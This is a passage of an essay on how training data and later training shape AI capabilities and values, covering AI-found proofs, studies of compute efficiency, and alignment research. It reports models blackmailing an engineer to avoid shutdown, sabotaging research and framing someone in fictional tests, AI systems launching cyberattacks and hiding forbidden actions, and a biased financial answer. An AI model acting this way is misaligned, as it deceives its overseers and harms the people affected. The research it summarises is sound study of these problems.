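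The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that it proves the right statement, the one experts had already written for Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Several independent programs then checked the proof, including two that have been formally proven unable to accept a false one. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports further checks, including of a version with about 76,000 lines that researchers at Anthropic produced with Claude five days later. That version passed all six checkers.

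Claude also answered a question about infinite-dimensional spaces, the invariant subspace problem. If you rotate a ball, its axis stays where it is. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that every linear transformation of a finite-dimensional complex space likewise maps some line into itself. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles, maps some closed subspace into itself, other than zero and the whole space. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published an operator with no such subspace. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that three independent programs accepted the proof.

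The training text cannot have contained either proof, because neither existed yet. Some of the available text on the invariant subspace problem was also wrong. According to the audit, two preprints from 2023 contained supposed proofs of the opposite answer, so a model that only repeated the latest claims would have given the wrong answer.

Pretraining data can also make a model less likely to persist with hard problems. In August, Anthropic (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the proven minimum share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros that lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Claude initially expressed doubt about its result and continued only after some encouragement. Anthropic suggests that it may have learned from its training that such problems are very hard and that AI models are limited.

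Much of what went into the proofs came from people. The Riemann proof builds on an argument by the mathematician Stepanov and uses many published results. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement at length. In it, Alpöge, who chose the problem, describes leading the work towards a combination of two ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting. Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", and suggested a crucial quantity in the argument. The timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November and begins with a result from OpenAI. People had a smaller part in the invariant subspace proof. An internal Claude model found it, and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it and improved the presentation.

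Both proofs follow from the axioms of mathematics, so they don't violate the data processing inequality. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model can only repeat or average its sources. But they don't settle the dispute over reinforcement learning, because a verifier can help a model after training as well as during it.

Suppose a model writes each line of a 76,000-line proof correctly 99.9% of the time. Its chance of writing the whole proof without a mistake is about 1 in 10^33. If a checker rejects each wrong line and the model tries again, it needs to write only about 76 extra lines. Real proofs are harder, since a valid line may lead nowhere, but the example shows that checking can make a nearly impossible task easy without changing the model.

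Anthropic has not published a comparison of the model's performance on the same problem after pretraining, after mid-training and after reinforcement learning, with the same tools, guidance and computing power. Without that comparison, we don't know how much the corpus, reinforcement learning and the search for the proof each contributed.

### Tasks without a verifier

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, responded to the Riemann proof by predicting that the same methods would "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Many useful tasks have no such test. No program can decide, for example, whether a letter of condolence is kind or a history essay has the right emphasis.

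For these tasks, developers often use a reward model, trained on people's preferences between responses. It scores each new response, and reinforcement learning then trains the AI model to produce responses that score higher. Developers use the same technique to shape a model's values. The information comes from the people who compared the responses, so the reward model can reproduce their mistakes.

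Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, compared the two kinds of reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter base model on 5,000 prompts at a time, either mathematics problems or ordinary chat requests. For the chat scores below, another language model judged the responses.

| Training | MATH500 (mathematics) | AIME (hard mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
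|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training with a verifier improved chat much less than training with a reward model on chat requests. Using 46 times as many prompts with a verifier, covering many subjects, didn't close the gap. A verifier for final answers doesn't reward tone or helpful explanations, so more of the same training can't be expected to improve them much.

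The mathematics results are more surprising. A model trained on chat requests, with no answer key, did almost as well on MATH500 as one trained on mathematics with a verifier. It made fewer reasoning errors than the base model, so it had learned more than how to format its answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may be able to detect correct reasoning to some extent. The reward model had 8 billion parameters, twice as many as the model it helped train, and had been trained on a large set of human preferences.

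The results also fit the view that much of the ability was already in the base model and that various rewards can draw it out. But the trained models still led at 32 attempts per problem on AIME, the largest number tested. In Yue and colleagues' tests, the base model sometimes took the lead only after hundreds of attempts, so this result doesn't settle the question.

The verifier's advantage was largest on AIME, the hardest of the mathematics tests. It is likely to matter even more for problems no person has solved, because people can't reliably say which of two attempts is better if they can't follow either. Nobody could have judged the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis by reading it. In medicine or economics, a model can propose an equally unfamiliar idea, but testing it may take a clinical trial or years of observation.

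## How much of past progress came from data

Developers have improved their training data, model designs and training methods while also spending far more on computing. A model from 2025 differs from one from 2019 in all these respects, so its better scores don't show how much each change contributed. Researchers try to separate the causes by measuring how much compute each improvement saves.

### Compute multipliers

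*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the compute multiplier as a function, f(C), because it can change with the size of the compute budget, C. The improved method needs C/f(C) compute to match what the old one achieves with C. If the old method needs 10^19 FLOPs and the new one needs 2 × 10^18, the multiplier is 5. At a budget a thousand times larger, the multiplier for the same two methods might be 50.

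Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, expresses improvements in methods as multiples of compute. A developer with a method five times as efficient and ten times the compute gets the result that the old method would have reached with 50 times the compute. Because these gains multiply, a simple way to divide the credit is to use logarithms. For example, gains of 2 times and 8 times combine to 16 times, which is four doublings. The larger gain accounts for three of the four, so it gets 75% of the credit.

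Most estimates of total progress compare models that companies have released. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the yearly gain at roughly 4 to 8 times, depending on the method and the model family used as a baseline. Epoch AI lists estimates of the yearly gain from 1.1 to 300 times, and its own best guess is 10 times. Such comparisons can't separate the effects of better text and better methods, because a new model usually comes with both.

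### Yearly recipes and yearly corpora

An experiment from September 2026 separated the effect of data from that of the training recipe by training models on combinations of the two that no company had released. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose one public recipe for building and training a model and one public corpus. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The earliest corpus is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had upvoted, and the latest is UltraFineWeb, a strictly filtered selection from a far larger crawl.

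The researchers could then train a model with the 2019 recipe on 2025 text, or with the 2025 recipe on 2019 text. They used five budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOPs, and looked for the best balance of parameters and tokens for each combination. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks of mostly multiple-choice questions. At the largest budget, the improvements in data from 2019 to 2025 gave a multiplier of 12.0, and those in recipes gave 3.7.

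These are very small models. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 FLOPs is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens. Our World in Data reports an estimate of 9.4 × 10^26 FLOPs for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about 94 million times as much. The researchers warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which have more capacity to spare for poor text. They also think the multipliers understate the value of model research, because much of it went into keeping huge training runs stable and affordable, which isn't a problem for small runs.

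The experiment's small scale also hides one advantage of the newer corpora, their larger size. OpenWebText has enough text for every run in the experiment, so being smaller didn't affect its results. A run as long as the pretraining in *K2-Horizon* would have to go through it nearly 1,700 times.

The choice of benchmark also affects how datasets rank. Models trained on the Pile, a corpus with 22 sources that include medical papers, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than models trained on OpenWebText. The researchers attribute this to such text helping little with the general English questions in OLMES. The ranking might well be different on a test of medicine or law.

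### Dividing a joint gain

Moving from the 2019 recipe and corpus to the 2025 pair gave a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. That is well below the 44 times (12.0 × 3.7) expected if the two separate gains multiplied. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall among improvements to the model alone. The gains from the changes they tested, measured one at a time, multiply to 21.7 times, but the changes together gave 7.9 times.

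When gains overlap, the credit each one gets depends on which is counted first. The researchers did not split the combined gain, so the table below is a separate calculation based on their figures.

| Order | Gain from data | Gain from recipes | Data's share, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data first | 12.0 | 1.2 | 92% |
| Recipes first | 4.0 | 3.7 | 52% |
| Average of both orders | 7.0 | 2.1 | 72% |

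This kind of average is the Shapley value from game theory, which gives each cause its average contribution over all possible orders. In the table, we assume that the researchers measured each separate gain with the 2019 version of the other ingredient. If they used the 2025 version instead, the gains in the first two rows swap and the average stays at 72%.

Both orders answer a sensible question. A developer with only 2019 methods and text would gain a factor of 12 from better text, while one with the 2025 recipe would lose a factor of 4 by going back to the 2019 corpus. The average treats both causes alike, but nothing in the experiment makes it the true share. Dividing the credit in proportion to the logarithms of the two separate gains, for example, would give data 66%.

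This overlap can be consistent with another of the experiment's findings, that recipes and corpora hardly interact in their effect on scores, because the same number of points can correspond to different amounts of compute. The sum of one fixed effect for each recipe and one for each corpus explained 88% of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations.

Suppose tenfold more compute raises the score by 3 points with the old recipe and data, 5 with only the data replaced, 4 with only the recipe replaced and 6 with both replaced. Suppose also that, at some compute budget, the new data raise the score by 5 points, the new recipe by 2 and both together by 7. The new data would then reduce the compute needed to match the old score by a factor of 10, the new recipe by a factor of 10^(2/4) = 3.2, and both together by a factor of 10^(7/6) = 14.7. The combined reduction is less than half the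 product of the separate ones, 10 × 3.2 = 32, even though the score gains add exactly.

The real curves may not look like this. The 88% also comes from a single run of each combination, and the remaining 12% includes both chance variation and any real interaction.

These shares cover only the gain in efficiency, which is one part of progress. Our World in Data estimates that compute for notable models grew about 4.3-fold a year, or 6,300-fold over six years. If that growth is combined with a 15-fold gain in efficiency, compute would account for 76% of progress, data for 17% and recipes for 7%. This is only an illustration, since it assumes that gains from tiny models carry over to huge ones.

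Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) reach a similar figure for compute with a different method in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They analysed the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Across all the models, many of them small, compute explains only 32% of the differences in scores.

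Their method doesn't isolate the effect of data, though. It counts a company's better text as part of that company's advantage, or as a peculiarity of one model. Since they calculate compute as 6ND, it counts training on more tokens as more compute, even if somebody had to find the extra text.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gains to two changes in method. The larger one is the switch from LSTMs, older networks that read text in order and keep a running memory, to Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. Gundlach's team trained both on C4 and compared their losses above an estimated minimum that no model can go below. Ten times as much compute cut this excess loss by 14% for LSTMs and 19% for Transformers.

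The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with compute. It was about 8-fold at one level of loss and 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolated to a typical large compute budget in 2023, it is 352-fold. The other big change, training smaller models on more text as Chinchilla did, gives an estimated 3.7-fold gain. All the other changes counted give a further 2.6-fold gain. Multiplied together, the gains come to about 3,360-fold, and the two big changes account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale.

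The extrapolation is long, because the largest Transformer tested had 29 million parameters and the 2023 budget is over 10,000 times larger than that of any experimental run. Changing the gap between the two scaling exponents by a quarter in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860 times.

They estimate that the gain from data was at most threefold, but call the figure highly uncertain and leave it out of the total. They ran no experiments on datasets and based the figure on results from *DataComp-LM*, where most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency. They note that *DataComp-LM* also claims a tenfold gain for its own new dataset. Leaving out that dataset, which dates from 2024, is reasonable in a history that ends in 2023. But the September 2026 experiment runs to 2025, and its 12-fold figure is close to that tenfold gain.

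The two studies also cover different changes in method. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs came before the September experiment's starting point. The experiment also could not detect the Chinchilla correction, because it gave every recipe a good balance of parameters and tokens. The next table shows another separate calculation, which assigns data the full 3 times, assumes that all the gains multiply, and removes from Gundlach and colleagues' total the changes that the experiment could not measure.

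| Changes in method included | Their combined gain | Data's share, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3,360 | 12% |
| All except the switch to Transformers | 9.6 | 33% |
| Also without the Chinchilla correction | 2.6 | 53% |
| Also without mixtures of experts | 1.3 | about 80% |

OLMo 2 is a dense model, so the last row is the fairest comparison with the experiment's 72%. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the starting year and in what counts as a method. The Chinchilla correction, for example, is hard to classify because it means using more text per parameter. Counting it as data progress would raise data's share in the first row from 12% to 26%.

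The choice of baseline can determine whether there is any progress to explain. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who builds ever larger mixture-of-experts models without changing the method. If these models are always twice as efficient as dense Transformers, their efficiency multiplier stays at 2 against that baseline but rises by about 63% a year against LSTMs, because LSTMs make poorer use of each increase in compute.

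The constant factor of 2 for mixtures of experts may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one estimate of 7 times at 10^22 FLOPs and another of 20 times at 10^20 FLOPs, and in both, the gain grows with scale. A larger gain would reduce data's share in the first three rows of the table.

### Loss and benchmark scores

Measuring efficiency by loss tends to hide the contribution of data. Loss is an average over a particular collection of text, so a training corpus can lower it simply by resembling that collection. Gundlach and colleagues avoid this problem by using C4 for every model, but this keeps the data fixed, so their measurements can't include gains from better data.

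Researchers can use benchmarks to compare corpora, but filtering a corpus can raise benchmark scores without helping a model predict other text. A twelvefold gain on OLMES could therefore come with a much smaller improvement in loss on general web text, or none.

The ranking of recipes can also depend on the measure. In the September experiment, the recipe from GPT-NeoX, an open model from 2022, scored below the older GPT-2 recipe on OLMES at the largest budget, but had a lower loss on held-out text from FineWeb-Edu.

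*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) likewise expects better data to improve benchmark scores but probably not loss. It considers nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat costs $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. The essay suggests that this 600-fold saving could consist of these factors:

- 6 from cheaper hardware
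- 5 from better learning algorithms
- 2.5 from software that uses the hardware more efficiently
- 8 from better data

Excluding hardware and the software that runs on it, data would account for 56% of the progress. But the factors behind this estimate are guesses that fit the total, and other guesses would fit it equally well.

### Three corpora and one new design

A comparison with much larger models also suggests that the choice of corpus matters a lot. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) tests Canon layers, a small addition to a network that passes information directly from each token to the next few. In Transformers with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, these layers raised the average score on 13 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.5 points.

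To explain its choice of training text, the paper cites a comparison by the chipmaker Nvidia, which trained models with 8 billion parameters, each on a trillion tokens from a different corpus. The model trained on Nemotron-CC, Nvidia's own filtered and partly rewritten web text, scored on average 3 points higher than the one trained on the *DataComp-LM* dataset and 7 points higher than the one trained on FineWeb-Edu. Nvidia's averages and the paper's cover different sets of benchmarks, but the gap between corpora is several times larger than the gain from the new design.

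Each of these runs took about 5 × 10^22 FLOPs, nearly 5,000 times the largest budget in the September experiment, so good text still helped at that scale. However, Canon layers are a single small change, and a few corpora can't represent all progress in data. Careful tuning mattered too. The paper's ordinary Transformer, without Canon layers, scored 2.5 points higher than Nvidia's had with the same corpus and budget, which is nearly as much as the gap between Nemotron-CC and the *DataComp-LM* dataset.

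### Arguments for a larger share

Epoch AI finds it hard to believe that better algorithms alone could explain the usual estimates of efficiency gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have broadly similar designs and came out nearly six years apart. If efficiency had improved 10 times a year, it would have risen close to a millionfold between them.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge, who is credited with the best case for data, argues that developers have replaced raw web text with heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. The data-labelling company Surge AI has had revenue of over a billion dollars, which fits his argument. Spending on that scale is evidence that developers value better data, but it doesn't measure how much compute the data save.

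Synthetic text also makes it harder to measure how much progress came from data. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training compute, a multiplier of over 30. But this figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT. A developer who had to train BERT first would save no compute overall, so part of what looks like progress in data comes from compute used earlier to train other models.

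Epoch AI concludes that better data and methods whose gains grow with scale were both important to past progress. It is "not yet totally convinced that the numbers add up" for the data explanation, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic text and still found very rapid progress. But models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by methods that need scale.

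### Gains from later training

None of these estimates properly covers post-training. The September experiment tested only pretrained models and used no new synthetic or expert-written data. Gundlach and colleagues also leave out reinforcement learning, though they cite an estimate that the first reasoning models gained as much from it as they would have from 10 times more pretraining compute. No one can reliably estimate how efficient post-training is, because companies publish too little about the compute they use for it.

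The omission matters more for recent models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's figures, in which GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

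Including post-training would also make "data" harder to define. Epoch AI counts the practice environments that companies buy for reinforcement learning as data spending. These environments supply problems, which are data, but they also score the model's attempts, which is part of the training objective. A study could attribute much of o3's improvement to either data or the objective, depending on how it classified the environments.

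Pretraining has also changed since these studies. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's results on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 per year afterwards. Because the sample was fixed, easier test text can't explain the faster fall, but the loss curve alone doesn't show whether better training text, better methods or more compute caused it.

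Data's share of past progress may also be a poor guide to its share of future progress. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that past improvements mostly brought training data closer to the quality of the best human work, by removing poor text and recording what experts already knew. To go further, developers need examples better than any that people have produced. Reinforcement learning can already supply some, but Forethought expects these examples to be harder to make than good human examples were to collect.

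## How data and later training each shape a model's values and conduct

Post-training clearly affects how a model behaves, since it turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions politely. It is less clear how much of a model's conduct comes from the pretraining corpus. Researchers call a model aligned if it acts as its developers intend, and misaligned if it deceives people, resists shutdown or otherwise works against them. Developers have mostly tried to align models in post-training, as if pretraining gave a model knowledge but no particular character.

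Anthropic concludes that human-like behaviour seems to be a default that developers don't have to instil in models. It gives the example of Claude promising to bring employees their snacks itself and saying it would be wearing a blazer and tie.

### Text about AI systems

The web contains many stories, articles and research papers about AIs that lie, seize power or turn on their makers. A model playing the part of an AI assistant may draw on this text to predict how an AI would act, and then act that way itself.

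In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the team removed the roughly 9% of documents that mentioned AI or sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, and repeated some of the remaining text to keep the corpus the same size. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AIs facing a high-stakes choice, which showed the AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other. These documents imitated news reports, research papers and science fiction, and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

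The test had 4,174 questions, each offering an AI two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks, and the team wrote no documents to match them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

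| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the model with ordinary text and the model with bad examples had little overall preference on the matching questions. Only the good examples produced a strong preference. They also worked on the textbook questions, where the bad examples made no difference.

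Removing text about AI helped much less than adding good examples, and doing both worked about as well as adding good examples alone. This may be because many of the good examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action and then rejects it. A model trained without text about AI has hardly any examples of an AI facing such a choice.

### What survives post-training

The team then gave all four models the same post-training on 2.15 million example conversations, followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse responses. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary pretraining text still chose the misaligned action on 34% of the matching questions, compared with 9% for the model with good examples.

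This doesn't show that pretraining matters more than post-training, because the safety examples used in post-training mostly dealt with people misusing a model, such as by asking for dangerous information, rather than with a model deceiving people or seeking power. Post-training on those subjects might have closed much of the gap.

The good documents also worked when the team added them late. Before post-training, both good and bad documents had a larger effect if the model saw them near the end of pretraining. After post-training, a model that had seen good documents throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for one that had seen them only in the last 1% of its training. The late method used about a tenth as much synthetic text, and a developer can apply it to an existing model without repeating all of pretraining.

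Tice and colleagues describe the loss in other abilities as minimal. The average score on seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when training included good documents throughout, and to 47% when it included them late. However, the model trained with them throughout had a large drop on ARC-Easy, a test of easy science questions, from 85% to 74%. The team had the resources for only one run of each kind, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

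The test is also simple. A model that picks the better of two written options may still behave badly in a long task with tools, where nobody lists the options.

### Toxic text and later detoxification

Developers commonly remove toxic text, such as insults and slurs, before pretraining. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that this can make a model harder to correct later. They trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of text from C4 (about 20 billion tokens) and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points.

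In their explanation, a network represents each concept roughly as a direction in its internal activity. The network has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. They measure a concept's entanglement by the largest overlap between its direction and any other concept's, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for some harmless concept, pushing the activity one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.8 units away from the harmless concept. With an overlap of 0.3, the same correction would do much less damage.

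In a tiny network that had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions, a pattern that was rare in the training data overlapped more with the others. This overlap fell towards the average as researchers added more examples of the pattern. Toxicity may be a rare pattern of this kind in a corpus with little toxic text.

The billion-parameter models gave some support to this idea. When the corpus was 25% 4chan, a simple classifier that read a model's internal activity recognised toxic text only about one percentage point more accurately on average. But more components had especially high accuracy, and those are the ones that matter for steering, which pushes the activity of selected components away from toxicity as the model generates text. The table gives toxicity scores on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups, and the loss on ordinary web text.

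| Steering | Toxicity, clean corpus | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean corpus | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Comparing the models at the same steering strength exaggerates the benefit, because medium and strong steering did more damage to the model trained with toxic text. Comparing settings with a similar loss is fairer. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model both gave a loss of nearly 2.9, and the 4chan model's toxicity was less than half as high. But on a second set of prompts, the 4chan model scored 14.3 for toxicity and the clean model 13.3 at those same settings, so the advantage disappeared.

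Training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses gives stronger evidence. After this training, the clean model scored 38.9 on ToxiGen and 29.7 on the second set. The model with 10% toxic text scored 27.5 and 13.0, with almost the same loss. With ordinary fine-tuning on good responses, the benefit was much smaller, about two points on ToxiGen.

Adding more toxic text eventually stopped helping. After steering, toxicity was lowest in models trained on data with 10% 4chan text. It rose again beyond that, though it stayed below the clean model's. After preference training, the results were about the same at 10% and 15% and worse at 20%. Li and colleagues recommend that developers find the right share by experiment, because the theory doesn't predict it and a larger model may need a different amount.

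### How both results can be true

The studies found that bad text made models behave worse right after pretraining, though they seem to give opposite advice about such text. Documents about badly behaved AIs increased misaligned choices on the matching questions, and 4chan posts increased toxicity.

They also partly agree about what happens after post-training. The model that had learned from bad examples throughout pretraining was then less misaligned than the model trained on ordinary text, though more misaligned than the one trained on good examples. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. The 4chan posts seem to work the same way. But Tice and colleagues also found that other ways of adding bad examples left a model more misaligned even after post-training, so the result is not a reason to add such text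 freely.

These results may be compatible if a model needs both a clear concept of bad conduct and to learn that it shouldn't act that way. The good documents provide both, because they often describe the tempting action and the reasons for rejecting it. The 4chan posts provide only the concept, so the model improves only if a later training stage uses that concept. This is a hypothesis, and the two teams measured different kinds of conduct in models of different sizes.

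### Removing a chosen body of knowledge

A developer may want a model to lack certain knowledge entirely, such as how to make a biological weapon. Training the model to refuse leaves the knowledge in place, and users can often get around the refusal. Removing the relevant text before pretraining is more thorough, because no prompt can draw out what the model never learned.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this with medicine as a harmless stand-in. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, using models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. A classifier labelled each token as medical or not. In the stricter version, they replaced the medical tokens with a blank marker and didn't train the model to predict them. An article about farming that mentions salmonella in one sentence therefore loses only a few words,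 whereas a whole-document filter must keep or discard the entire article.

At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. The model trained with document filtering matched an ordinary model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. On two medical exams, the token-filtered model scored close to guessing, and its written answers were often nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

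Filtering lowered biology scores on MMLU slightly, while scores in other sciences and the humanities didn't change noticeably. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology performance less than document filtering. Stricter filters, which removed up to half of all tokens, reduced performance more on everything, although larger models partly made up for this by learning more from the remaining text.

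Filtering also became more effective as models grew. Extra compute makes an ordinary model much better at medicine but helps one trained on filtered data far less, since it has so little medical text to learn from. Large models can learn to handle junk text, but they can't easily make up for missing useful text. This trend might reverse, because the classifier's labels are wrong about 11% of the time and a much larger model might learn enough from the medical passages that slip through. A model with a search engine could also look up what the filter removed.

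Filtering held up fairly well when the researchers tried to train the knowledge back in. They compared it with a leading "unlearning" method, which alters a model after pretraining to suppress specific knowledge. Restoring the largest model's medical ability took 13 times as much text after token removal as after unlearning.

After training to refuse medical questions, the model with token removal refused them twice as often as an ordinary model did, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model that knows no medicine can still recognise medical questions because it only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Models that see little toxic text are worse at recognising toxicity, and they can't rely on unfamiliar words because an insult can consist entirely of common ones. The filtered models were worse than ordinary ones at telling one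 branch of medicine from another, so a developer couldn't easily teach them to refuse questions about infectious disease but answer questions about neurology.

Some knowledge that people could use to cause harm also has legitimate uses, and deleting it from a model takes it away from every user. Anthropic has studied storing such knowledge instead in separate parts of a model that a developer can switch on or off.

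### Training on reasons and advice

Later training can also fail to affect parts of a model's conduct. In 2025 Anthropic reported that, in a fictional scenario, models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 models, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown. Claude's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, but in the scenario Claude acted on its own with tools.

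*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that Claude fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in dramatic stories. Their evidence is that misconduct was more common when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This agrees with the finding that text about AI influences how a model behaves as an assistant.

They then tried different kinds of further training on Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the average rate of misconduct in three fictional dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

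| Further training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also explains its values | 30 million | 3% |
| More dilemmas with explanations | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% |

In the second and third rows, the AI resisted the temptation every time. The main difference was that the responses in the third row more often discussed why, so the reasons seem to have mattered a great deal. To get these responses, the team gave Claude extra instructions about honesty, openness and respect for rules, then deleted the instructions before training.

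The advice data looked much less like the test, since the user had the dilemma and Claude only discussed it. The team had Claude rewrite each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no further training. So the result depends on carefully written advice and doesn't show that conversations about ethics help in general.

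Training on cases like the test can also hide a problem without fixing it. On a broader automated audit, the model trained on advice behaved better overall than the models trained on test-like dilemmas. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no training on these dilemmas.

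The team also trained on documents with next-token prediction, as in pretraining. They generated documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably, many set in undramatic situations such as a difficult conversation. Training on a large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning on safety tasks. More varied safety training also helped. Even adding descriptions of tools Claude didn't need made reinforcement learning somewhat more effective on the fictional dilemmas.

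### How far good conduct carries over

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) gives a more cautious view from the same company. Lindsey's team studies the internal workings of Claude, and the update warns that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It also reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

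This is compatible with the results from May. Training on advice generalised further than training on similar dilemmas. It carried over to three fictional dilemmas and a broader audit, but real tasks are far more varied than either test. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't test. Tice and colleagues found that good examples in pretraining did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of unsafe behaviour makes it behave badly in many other ways.

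It is also hard to tell whether a model acts on the reasons it gives. The explanations in the advice data were part of Claude's replies to users, and a model can learn to write a good explanation without using it to decide. Reading a model's reasoning is becoming a less reliable check, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

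The AI researcher Owain Evans hopes that the effects of narrow training in good behaviour might spread as widely as those of narrow training in bad behaviour. But he has also found subtle failures in released models, according to Qureshi's summary of an interview. When users asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, it gave lower estimates if they mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic, but not if they mentioned Google or OpenAI. A user who sees only one of these estimates cannot notice the bias.

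## What developers are responsible for

When a model repeats a prejudice or a false claim, its developer can answer that the model only reflects its data. Set out in steps, the defence is:

1. The data determine what the model writes.
2. The developer didn't write the data.
3. Nobody is responsible for something they neither wrote nor could change.
4. So the developer isn't responsible for what the model writes.

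The third premise is plausible, but it has two conditions, and the second premise meets only one. For the defence to work, it must also be true that the developer could not have changed the data or the output. That is hard to believe when the company discards most web text before training.

### Testing the premises

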